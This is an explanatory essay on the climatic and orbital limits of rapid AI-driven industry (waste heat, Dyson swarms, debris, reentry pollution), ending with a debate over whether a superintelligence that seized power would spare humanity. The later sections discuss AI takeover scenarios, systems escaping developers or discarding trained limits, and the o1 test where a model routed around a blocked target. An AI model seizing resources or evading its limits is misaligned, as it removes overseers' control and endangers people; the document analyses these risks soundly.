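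Without waste heat the temperature would be T₀, and the balance would be (1 − A)S/4 = τσT₀⁴. Dividing the first equation by the second removes both τ and σ:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S)

Writing T as T₀ + ΔT and taking the fourth root gives Balbi and Lingam's formula:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

As long as Q is small compared with sunlight, each watt per square metre adds about 0.3 K. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.)

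People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. Averaged over the Earth's surface and the year, that is 0.04 W/m², which by the formula warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The total forcing from human influences on the climate is nearly eighty times as large. Today waste heat matters only where people concentrate it. It already warms dense cities noticeably, and Fortune (2026) reported on heat islands around data centres, based on a study that had not yet been peer reviewed. A gigawatt released over one square kilometre is 1,000 W/m², several times the average sunlight there, though the wind soon spreads the heat out.

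### How much growth the balance allows

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. The lower is 6 K, because ecosystem simulations suggest that this much warming in a short time could collapse biodiversity worldwide as species lose others they depend on. The higher is about 42 K, at which enough water vapour may reach the upper atmosphere for the planet to gradually lose its water to space. The table adds a threshold of 1 K and starts from today's 0.04 W/m². Growth of 2% a year is about the average since 1800.

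| Warming | Waste heat needed, W/m² | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2% growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K, formula alone | 3.3 | 83 | 220 | 6.4 |
| 1 K, with climate feedbacks | 1.16 | 29 | 170 | 4.9 |
| 6 K, formula alone | 20 | 510 | 315 | 9.0 |
| 6 K, with climate feedbacks | 7.0 | 170 | 260 | 7.4 |
| 42 K, formula alone | 172 | 4,300 | 420 | 12.1 |

The table includes rows with feedbacks because the formula holds the albedo and the greenhouse effect fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground. The roughly 1.1 W/m² of extra heat that the Earth sends to space for each degree of warming already includes such effects. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls this the feedback parameter and estimates it at 1.16 W/m² per degree. The formula implies about 3.3 W/m² per degree, so a given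 amount of waste heat would probably cause nearly three times the warming that the formula predicts. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their figures are likely to be underestimates. The 6 K row with feedbacks is rougher than the others because the feedback parameter may not stay constant over such a large change.

They also compare the formula with simulations that Mark Flanner, a climate scientist, published in 2009. For the continental United States and western Europe in 2100, with 1.2 W/m² of waste heat, the formula gives warming of 0.36 K and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 K. This match is weaker support for the formula than it appears, because wind carries heat out of a warm region into cooler ones, which limits the region's own warming. If the whole planet released 1.2 W/m², the heat could not spread to cooler regions in this way, and the feedback parameter implies warming of about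 1 K.

Such errors affect the timing much less than they affect the warming, because growth compounds. Suppose engineers cut the heat from each unit of useful work to a tenth, which Balbi and Lingam think possible only in theory. An industry growing 2% a year would then reach the same warming about 116 years later, and one that doubled every year would reach it 3.3 years later.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a more extreme limit, the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. By their equations, the surface would then reach 100°C in a little over 60 years, compared with more than 300 at 3%. Smith works at the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper concludes that growth would eventually have to move into space. The arithmetic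 holds for any steady growth rate, but 100°C is a poor choice of limit because people would be in trouble long before then. At 15% growth, with feedbacks included, the first degree of warming would take about 22 years.

### How fast an industry could double

Machines that build more machines might double their energy use every year, which human economies have never done. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how long a fully automated industry would take to double.

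One of its estimates compares what factories produce with what they cost. The value American manufacturing adds each year is about half the value of its machinery and buildings, so if all of that went into more machinery, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night. It could earn its price in about five months, but including the new factories it would need raises the figure to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering then lowers it again. The main text gives about a year for the first doublings, while the appendix's final figure is "a few years". Forethought expects growth to speed up as producers gain experience, until the number of robots doubles in weeks or even days, as populations of rats and fruit flies can.

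Critics think the estimated final speed may be too slow, because evolution did not select for the fastest way to copy a useful machine, and a superintelligence might learn more from each robot it built than human engineers do. They also think the early speed may be too fast, because the estimates assume that all output goes into growth. People now consume about 80% of what they produce, and if that continued, each doubling would take five times as long. A solar-powered industry also cannot double before its panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them, which takes about a year for today's panels. Thin panels built to last only a year or so could in principle do this within weeks.

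Doubling the number of robots also doesn't double total energy use. Factories have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and at 100 watts each, it would take about 21 doublings before they used as much energy as people use today. Their heat would be trivial until the last few of those doublings. From then on, the figures in the table apply. If energy use doubled every three years, the bare formula gives one degree of warming after 19 years and six degrees after 27. If it doubled every year, this would take 6.4 and 9 years, and if it doubled every month, about six and nine months.

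Forethought calculates a "carrying capacity" for the Earth by assuming that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches it. This is about 10^16 watts, or 20 W/m² averaged over the Earth's surface. If the energy came from nuclear plants instead, the formula would give almost 6 K of warming, and feedbacks could nearly triple that. The figure is therefore a limit on the robots' energy supply, and would be far too high as a limit on the heat people could safely live with.

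Because the oceans warm slowly, surface temperatures would lag behind the heat output of an industry that doubled every year. A rough calculation using the heat capacity of the upper ocean suggests that, at any given time, the surface would have reached only about a sixth of the warming that the current heat output would eventually cause. Unlike carbon dioxide, which keeps trapping heat after emissions stop, machines add no more heat once they are shut down. The surface would then begin to cool within months, but heat stored in the deep ocean would take much longer to escape.

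### Solar power and dark panels

Good solar panels are dark, so they absorb sunlight that would otherwise have gone back to space. All of it ends up as heat, some in the panel and some wherever people use the electricity. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar-powered computing "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects heat that the Sun already supplies, but this would be true if panels reflected as much light as the ground beneath them.

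Balbi and Lingam work out the size of this effect. If panels with albedo Aₛ cover a share f of the planet, they collect P = f(1 − Aₛ)S/4 and add heat Qₛ = f(A − Aₛ)S/4. Dividing one by the other gives:

Qₛ = P × (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

For perfectly black panels this is 0.3P, where P is all the light the panels absorb. Balbi and Lingam point out that this result is a lower bound because it ignores conversion losses. Without those losses, solar power would add 70% less heat than nuclear or fossil energy. But a panel that turns 20% of the light into electricity must absorb five watts to deliver one, so it adds 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 watts of heat. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts for each watt it delivers. At realistic efficiencies, solar power warms the planet about half as much as nuclear power for the same electricity.

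The heat that panels add can depend heavily on the surface beneath them. The planet's albedo of 0.3 comes mostly from clouds, while panels change only the reflectivity of the surface. Bright desert reflects about 40% of sunlight, so a panel there that reflects 5% adds roughly 1.8 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Over dark forest it adds about 0.4 watts, and over open ocean almost none. A system told to minimise waste heat would therefore favour the sea or the forest, even though covering forest would cause other environmental harm.

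The amount of sunlight reaching Earth also limits how much warming solar panels can cause. If perfectly black panels covered the entire Earth, the planet would absorb all 340 W/m² of incoming sunlight, and the formula gives 27 K of warming. An industry could exceed this only by using another energy source or bringing in sunlight from space. Even supplying Forethought's 10^16 watts as electricity from 20%-efficient panels would require more area than all the land on Earth.

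### The claim of a 6.5-year countdown

A much nearer date comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They claim that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and they propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary. (The existing planetary boundaries are proposed limits on nine processes in the Earth system, within which conditions are thought to stay safe for people.)

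They assume the world is 0.3°C below 1.5°C of warming and estimate that warming the Earth by one degree takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, which leaves a buffer of 1.42 × 10^23 joules. They then divide this by the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet gains heat. An imbalance of 1.36 W/m² adds 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, so the buffer lasts 6.5 years.

The calculation has no separate term for AI's heat. The imbalance comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases and the loss of reflective particles. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, not all of it for AI. Spread over the Earth, that is about 0.0001 W/m², or about 1/12,500 of the imbalance. Even if the measured imbalance included none of this heat, adding it would bring the date forward by less than five hours.

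Later in the paper, Zhu and Zhu write the imbalance as the heat from ordinary human activity, plus the heat from AI, minus what AI saves by making society more efficient. Human waste heat is only about 0.04 W/m², so this equation can't produce an imbalance of 1.36 W/m². Zhu and Zhu also suggest that unchecked AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Even a five-year countdown would require extra heat averaging about 0.4 W/m² from the start, ten times the heat from all present human energy use and about 3,800 times that from data centres.

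The date itself is not absurd as a climate forecast. *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the world will pass 1.5°C around 2030. Warming had already reached 1.37°C in 2025, leaving less than half the buffer that Zhu and Zhu assume. They partly make up for this by using an imbalance higher than the 1.12 W/m² that Forster and colleagues report for 2013 to 2025, and by treating the ocean as if it warmed evenly with the surface. Passing 1.5°C would raise the risk of several tipping points, but the evidence on those thresholds doesn't support a sudden collapse of the global ecosystem at that temperature.

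AI can still add to global warming through the fuel that powers it. Burning a kilogram of natural gas gives off about 50 million joules and produces 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. By the standard forcing formula, that carbon dioxide traps heat at a rate of a little over two watts. Within a year it has trapped as much heat as the flame gave off, and a good part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A limit on waste heat alone would therefore miss most of the warming from a data centre that runs on gas.

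### Collectors around the Sun

An industry that needed more energy than the sunlight reaching Earth could supply could collect more in space. A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who discussed the idea in 1960. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, so a swarm could collect a great deal without blocking any of the Earth's sunlight. Whether a superintelligence would avoid blocking it depends on what it cares about, but even a swarm that blocked none could change the climate.

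*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) studies collectors made of ordinary photovoltaic material, which work badly when hot and so are better placed far from the Sun. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit do not shade the Earth, but they absorb sunlight that would have left the solar system and radiate some of it back inwards as infrared. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm outside the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K. At today's air pressure, the oceans would boil well before that. pv magazine, which interviewed Peters, reports that such a structure would not endanger life on Earth, but this can be true only of a partial swarm or one combined with some means of cooling the planet.

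Peters's partial swarm would lie at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It would cover 22% of a sphere at that distance, produce 4% of the Sun's power as electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. Building it would take 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon, so the mining could threaten people more directly than the warming.

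Warming would stay under 3 K only if the collectors sent most of their heat outwards. In Peters's design, according to pv magazine, a black outer layer helps to keep them cool. By a rough calculation, if they radiated equally from both faces, the Earth would receive about 27 W/m² averaged over its surface, and the bare formula would give about 8 K of warming. A builder that cared only about electricity would also want cool panels, so its interests would partly match people's, but it would have no reason to accept a small loss of efficiency to spare the Earth the last few degrees. If Peters's figure leaves out climate feedbacks, as Balbi and Lingam's does, the real warming could be well above 3 K.

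The swarm would produce 15.6 × 10^24 watts, about 90 million times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Delivering one part in 1.5 billion of this power to machines on Earth would release heat averaging 20 W/m² over the planet's surface, enough to warm it by 6 K according to the bare formula. Operators who compared this share only with the swarm's total output could call it negligible.

### One per cent less sunlight

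Collectors between the Earth and the Sun would instead cool the planet. Blocking 1% of sunlight would reduce the power the Earth absorbs by 2.4 W/m². Reducing S by 1% in the energy balance gives a cooling of 0.7 K, while using the IPCC's feedback parameter gives about 2 K. The coldest part of the last ice age was about 5 to 7 K colder than the preindustrial centuries.

These figures assume that none of the missing energy reaches the Earth in another form. Collectors turn the light they absorb into heat, and they have to radiate that heat somewhere. If a swarm surrounded the Sun evenly and used all its electricity on the spot, the same amount of energy as before would eventually flow past the Earth, but 1% of it would be infrared. The Earth would barely cool and might warm slightly, because it reflects less infrared than visible light. Plants would still have 1% less light to grow by. If the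 collectors instead formed a flat ring between the Earth and the Sun and radiated their heat up and down, away from the planets, the Earth would cool by nearly the full amount. An engineer who checked only how much sunlight a swarm blocked could therefore predict cooling when the Earth would warm.

### Moving the Earth

Sunlight also depends on the Earth's own orbit. It weakens with the square of the distance, so moving the planet 1% farther from the Sun would cut sunlight by 2%. This would cool the Earth by about 1.4 K by the energy balance alone, or about 4 K with feedbacks.

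The energy of a planet of mass m in an orbit of radius a around a star of mass M is −GMm/(2a), where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth, GMm/(2a) is 2.65 × 10^33 joules. Raising a by 1% therefore takes about 1% of this, or 2.6 × 10^31 joules. Nachtrieb and Smith put the sunlight that the Earth intercepts at 5.47 × 10^24 joules a year, so raising the orbit by 1% would take all the energy in that sunlight for nearly 5 million years.

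An industry on Earth could not supply this much energy, but Peters's partial Dyson swarm would produce it in about 19 days. Applying the force to the planet would be harder. The Earth's speed would have to change by about 150 metres per second in total. Doing this by throwing rock backwards along the orbit at 20 kilometres per second would use up 0.7% of the Earth, more than half the mass of the Moon. No ordinary launch industry could shift the orbit noticeably by accident.

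Using the gravity of a passing object to move the Earth would require supplying less energy. In *Astronomical engineering*, Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001) proposed steering a large asteroid or comet repeatedly past Jupiter and then the Earth, carrying orbital energy from one to the other. Each pass, about once every 6,000 years, would change the Earth's orbit slightly, to keep the planet habitable as the Sun slowly brightens. The danger to people is that a steering error could make the object, about 100 kilometres across, hit the Earth. An asteroid-mining industry that routed large bodies past the Earth would run the same risk, whether or not it changed the Earth's orbit.

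A change in the shape of the Earth's orbit or the tilt of its axis can matter even when total sunlight stays almost the same. The tilt varies naturally between about 22.1 and 24.5 degrees over 41,000 years. The orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle, varies between nearly 0 and about 0.06 over roughly 100,000 years. Even the most eccentric of these orbits raises total yearly sunlight by less than 0.2%. But these cycles, together with a slow wobble in the direction of the axis, change summer sunlight in the far north by as much as a fifth.

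*Variations in the Earth's Orbit* (Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton, 1976) found the cycles of Earth's orbit in ocean sediments that record past climates. When the orbit reduces summer sunlight in the north, snow survives until the next winter and builds up into ice sheets. The ice reflects sunlight, the air loses carbon dioxide to the ocean, and both changes cool the planet further. The orbit sets the timing of ice ages, but the ice and the loss of carbon dioxide cause most of the cooling.

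If an industry's mirrors or collectors shaded the far north in summer, the effect would be similar to tilting the planet, even if the global yearly average of sunlight stayed within a fraction of a per cent of normal. A limit on total sunlight would not rule this out, so it would have to cover seasons and latitudes as well. Ice sheets take thousands of years to grow, though, so the first harm would be a few years of bad harvests.

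### Debris and crowded orbits

Industry in space would most probably begin within about 2,000 kilometres of the ground, where most satellites fly. They move at around 7.5 kilometres per second, and two whose paths cross at an angle can collide at more than 10. At 10 kilometres per second, a one-kilogram fragment carries 50 million joules, as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT releases. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, struck the working satellite Iridium 33, and the collision left about 2,000 fragments large enough to track from the ground.

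*Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (Kessler and Cour-Palais, 1978) showed how fragments from such collisions could hit other satellites and produce more fragments. Doubling the number of objects in a region makes collisions about four times as frequent. The thin air at these heights removes debris more slowly at higher altitudes. Debris at 400 kilometres falls within a year or two, but at 800 kilometres it can stay up for a century or more, and above 1,000 for many centuries. Once collisions produce debris faster than the air removes it, the amount of debris grows even if nobody launches anything else.

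Such a cascade would probably take decades. It would kill few people directly, but everyone would gradually lose the weather forecasts, navigation and communications that depend on satellites in the affected orbits. Farmers, ships and emergency services rely on these, so most of the harm would come from failed warnings and lost harvests.

Operators now keep satellites apart by steering them. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, one every 1.8 minutes. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele and colleagues, 2025) estimates how soon a serious collision would happen if all steering stopped. The first version of the preprint gave an expected time of 2.8 days for June 2025, compared with 121 days for 2018. The figure is an average from a simplified model and covers a single collision, not a cascade, but it shows how much the safety of low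 orbit now depends on continuous control. If a single AI system steered most satellites, people who had to switch it off would have only days to replace it. They would also need a replacement if they had to stop whoever was spraying a reflective layer into the stratosphere.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computers in space, where some orbits get almost constant sunlight and nobody has to wait for a connection to the power grid. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres.

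A million satellites would be more than 80 times the number working in mid-2025. If their orbits were unrelated, close encounters would be several thousand times as frequent. Spreading the satellites over a wider range of altitudes and arranging them in matching orbits would make encounters much rarer, but the time available to prevent a collision after a loss of control could still fall from days to less than an hour. Satellites at altitudes near 2,000 kilometres would also leave debris that stayed in orbit for thousands of years.

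Zhu and Zhu see orbital computing as a way to keep AI's heat away from the Earth, but they warn that cooling is difficult because heat can escape through a vacuum only as radiation. A flat radiator at 300 K sheds about 800 W/m² from its two faces, so a gigawatt of computing needs more than a square kilometre of radiators, as well as several square kilometres of solar panels.

Satellites in low orbit also heat the Earth. A satellite can stay in sunlight by following the line between day and night. Its panels turn a quarter of the sunlight that hits them into electricity and absorb about 90% in all, so the satellite must shed about 3.6 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. At 550 kilometres, the Earth fills about 30% of the sky. If the satellite radiates evenly in all directions, about one watt of heat reaches the Earth for each watt of electricity, compared with 1.5 for panels on the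 ground and three for a nuclear plant. Aiming the radiators away from the Earth would reduce this, and in the much higher geostationary orbit, where the Earth fills less than 1% of the sky, the heating would almost disappear.

Zhu and Zhu also raise the heat of the launch as a concern, but it is easier to offset. A large rocket might burn 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of satellites, releasing about 5 × 10^11 joules per tonne of satellites. Satellites that ran 50 kilowatts of computing per tonne would use that much energy in about four months. The substances that rockets and satellites leave in the upper air are a more serious problem.

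### Metals and soot in the upper air

Operators usually dispose of low satellites by letting them burn up in the atmosphere, where the metal turns into vapour and then into fine particles. Murphy and colleagues sampled the stratosphere from a high-flying aircraft for *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (2023). They found that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid droplets contained aluminium and other metals in proportions that matched spacecraft alloys rather than meteors.

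*Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry* (Ferreira et al., 2024) estimates that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminium oxide when it burns up on re-entry. By the paper's figures, re-entries in 2022 left about 17 tonnes, and planned constellations could bring this to 360 tonnes a year. The particles may speed up the reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone, and they could take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer. Damage from today's satellites might therefore not appear until decades after operators have replaced them.

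The million satellites in SpaceX's application would far exceed these estimates. If each weighed a tonne and lasted five years, and operators let them all burn up, about 550 would re-enter each day, adding 200,000 tonnes of material to the upper atmosphere each year. That is more than ten times the roughly 15,000 tonnes of dust that arrive from space annually. The harm this would do is uncertain, because researchers have only begun to measure how the metals change clouds, droplets and ozone at that height. Designers could also choose other materials, or move old satellites away from the Earth.

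Replacing those satellites would take about 2,000 launches a year, each carrying 100 tonnes. Rockets that burn carbon-based fuel release soot directly into the stratosphere, where it stays for years and absorbs sunlight. *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions on Stratospheric Ozone and Global Climate* (Ryan et al., 2022) found that a tonne of rocket soot warms the atmosphere about 500 times as much as a tonne from sources near the ground. *The Climate and Ozone Impacts of Black Carbon Emissions From Global Rocket Launches* (Maloney et al., 2022) simulated 10,000 tonnes of rocket soot a year, about ten times what rockets emitted at the time. In the simulation, parts of the stratosphere warmed by 0.5 to 2°C and the ozone layer thinned.

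Methane rockets probably make less soot than kerosene rockets, but few people have measured their exhaust at altitude. If launches stopped, most of the soot would clear within a few years, but the satellites already in orbit would keep coming down, and their metals would keep sinking towards the ozone layer for decades.

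## The view that the system must care about people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that people cannot safely live alongside a superintelligence that does not care about them. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Soares, who also co-wrote the formal model of regions and resources, is its president. They argue this for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their argument, a system cares about people if what happens to them affects how it ranks its plans, whether or not it has feelings.

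Their main prediction, given in the answer *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* on the book's website, is that a rush to superintelligence will most likely end with the system consuming the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end, and humanity dying in the process. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

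### Why indifference would be enough

An indifferent system would have no wish to hurt anyone, but it can take the Earth's resources as well as those in space. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) and the formal model both give this answer to the suggestion that such a system would leave people alone and mine the asteroids.

A superintelligence could also kill people without touching the Earth, by capturing the Sun's output. Soares expects the planet would then freeze. It might instead overheat, depending on where the collectors sent their waste heat, but people would die either way.

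Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. He thinks the first system would find it easier to remove people than to protect everything it owned against whatever they built next. In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that such a system could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person. His reply works if the system is as powerful as Soares assumes, but a weaker one that was still fighting for control might not be able to spare the guards.

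Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them. He concludes that people would be safe with a system that enjoyed having them around more than anything else it could make from the same matter.

### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what it would cost such a system to leave the Earth its daylight. The Earth catches light over a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

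R²/(4d²) = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

A system that left Earth its sunlight and collected the rest would give up less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares the system to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. The system would likewise need a reason to spare the light, even though it would lose so little.

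The comparison is a little unfair to Arnault, whose family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame. People would also be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a present. Yudkowsky says his point is narrower. If Arnault gave away his whole fortune $77 at a time, he could make only about two billion gifts. There are far more possible gifts than that, so any particular one would be unlikely unless he wanted to make it. This is a good answer to people who argue only from the size of the solar system, but it leaves open how strong the wish would have to be.

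The figure is also a minimum, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. If the collectors lay halfway between them, the gap would have to be about 700,000 kilometres across to keep the whole Sun visible from the Earth. It would let through about five millionths of the Sun's light, some 12,000 times what reaches the Earth, unless other collectors caught the excess.

The gap would not protect the Earth from the swarm's heat either. If a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit radiated its heat evenly, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as sunlight, and would warm by about 70 K according to the bare warming formula. To keep people alive, the system would also have to steer its heat away from the Earth. This would probably take very little of the swarm's output, but the system would have to do it on purpose.

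### Why trade might not pay for it

People might hope to trade with a superintelligence for sunlight. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and each still ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

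Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes both countries will continue to exist. It compares only trade with no trade, and Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. People could pay for their sunlight only if they made more with it, by the system's standards, than the system could.

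A rough calculation suggests how hard that would be. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that land, at 20% efficiency, would produce about 80 kilowatts, enough to run 800 humanoid robots at 100 watts each. One person's work would have to be worth as much as the work of all those robots, less the cost of building them and the panels. If factories made food from electricity at 10% efficiency, a person would need only one kilowatt, but that much power would still run ten robots.

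Trade could protect people while they still owned the power stations and chip factories and could harm the system in a fight. Once the system no longer needed anything from them, their safety would depend on whether it kept its agreements. Comparative advantage gives it no reason to, so people would need either a system that valued keeping its word or someone strong enough to enforce the agreements.

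### Limits the system does not endorse

The argument so far assumes a system that always wants more. A less ambitious one might be content with a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky doubts that such systems would be the only ones for long. His simplest reason is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

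He also thinks ability comes with persistence. To make models solve hard problems, developers reward them for noticing mistakes, going back and trying another route. A strong chess program defends every pawn because its search for winning positions leads it to do so, and designing a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain would take extra work. As an example from AI, Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which a fault in the test put the target out of reach and the model found another way to get the answer.

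Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he doubts that a modest goal would stop a system from building an ambitious successor. If a system has a hundred goals and more energy would always help it achieve just one of them a little better, it has a reason to enclose the Sun.

Yudkowsky extends this to limits that developers train into a system. He writes that training might teach a model never to do anything strange, and that the model might keep to this on problems like those in its training, as long as it never became smart enough to reflect on what its makers had done to it. Once it was that smart, a limit it did not itself value would be another obstacle to its goal.

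The system might cause harm without breaking the limit. Suppose that a system making computer chips obeys a rule against emitting carbon dioxide but does not care about the climate. It picks the best plan the rule allows, which might release carbon tetrafluoride, another greenhouse gas. A system that cared about the climate would reject that plan, even if nobody had mentioned the gas.

The reasoning for this view is stronger than the evidence. The o1 test showed that a model will look for another route when the obvious one is blocked, but not that it will abandon a limit it understands and has learned to respect. People often keep laws and promises that frustrate them, and a system could likewise come to value a trained limit for its own sake. But developers would then have made the system care about the limit, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares say is necessary. They doubt that today's methods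 can do this reliably. Yudkowsky instead proposes an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

### The case that slight concern would be enough

Critics of this view mostly accept that complete indifference would be fatal, but they argue that a system that cared even very slightly would spare people, because doing so would use so few of its resources. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, argued this in a reply to Soares's post.

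Christiano estimates that killing people would gain a system between one billionth and one trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies willingly spend far more than that to protect nature, avoid the deaths of strangers and even respect gods that most of the people spending the money don't believe in. Christiano knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify being confident it wouldn't care even this much. He puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, and thinks Soares has given no good reason to go as high as 90%.

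The reason to spare people could also come from outside the system. If it expected to meet other civilisations, some of them might reward it for keeping people alive, or distrust it if it had not. Christiano adds that civilisations that survived elsewhere could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward the AIs that behave kindly. A system unsure whether it was in such a simulation would have some reason to be kind. He also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that a system should treat its own kindness as evidence that similar systems far away are being kind too, which would benefit its own goals there.

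These arguments sound odd, but they would need to shift a system's choices by only a billionth to save people. Soares finds the last one unconvincing, though he grants that a system might store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens. However, a tiny dislike of people, or a slight preference for turning the Earth into a data centre, could also be enough to doom them. Christiano makes this point too, and thinks such preferences are more likely to kill people than pure indifference. He thinks conflict between AI systems or during a takeover is an even more likely cause of death.

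Ryan Greenblatt breaks the estimate into parts in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures assume that AI systems have already seized power against their developers' intentions. He thinks it about 85% likely that such systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would fail to protect people from industrial growth. Together, these figures give a chance of about 70% that the systems would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

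Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone, after allowing for stronger motives and for systems that do not want to expand. When he includes deaths from the takeover itself and from systems that want people dead or drastically altered, he estimates that extinction occurs in about 25% of cases and that half of all people die on average.

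Greenblatt's figures depend heavily on the 85%. A commenter on his notes considered the same reasons and put it at no more than 10 to 15%. At 12%, a small motive would exist and be enough in only about one case in ten, and industrial growth would kill most people in nearly all the rest. Nobody can measure this number. In the discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then later cut it to about 20%.

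### Which kind of concern

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system could care slightly about people in many ways, most of which would do them little good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, they imagine a system that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

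They also expect the system's other preferences to distort any concern it had for people. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another of their answers, gives the example of wildlife conservation, in which people protect pandas but neglect the giant earwig. Many people would also, if they could, alter parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, so that the victims felt less pain. A system that preserved people in the same way might remove whatever it found unpleasant in them, such as loneliness or music.

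These examples are strong evidence against a good future but weaker evidence against survival, because people stay alive in several of them. The two sides partly disagree about what they are predicting. Soares told Christiano he found it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something rather like people, but he would count replacing people with an improved copy as killing them.

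Yudkowsky and Soares think a system could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, including things those people forgot to mention, so developers would not have to list every human value. They think humanity could one day learn to build such a system, but consider it unrealistic with present methods, in which developers grow a model through training and cannot read what it has learned.

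### The price of restraint on Earth

Sparing people would require giving up sunlight only once the system's industry surrounds the Sun. Before that, the industry has to grow on the Earth, and sparing people would mainly delay it. Christiano thinks that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a more important danger than a swarm around the Sun, and a more plausible one. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow a system by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year.

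Those guesses seem to assume that machines in space can build more machines from what they find there. Suppose they can't, and that the system limits its waste heat on the Earth to 1.16 W/m², enough to warm the planet by about 1 K. If it used a tenth of that power to launch rockets like today's, it could lift about 120 tonnes a second. If each tonne generated 50 kilowatts, the system would need just over three years to put as much power in orbit as it was allowed on the ground. A large rocket would take off nearly every second, which would badly damage the upper atmosphere. A month is believable if a small first shipment of machines could instead build more from material on the Moon or the asteroids.

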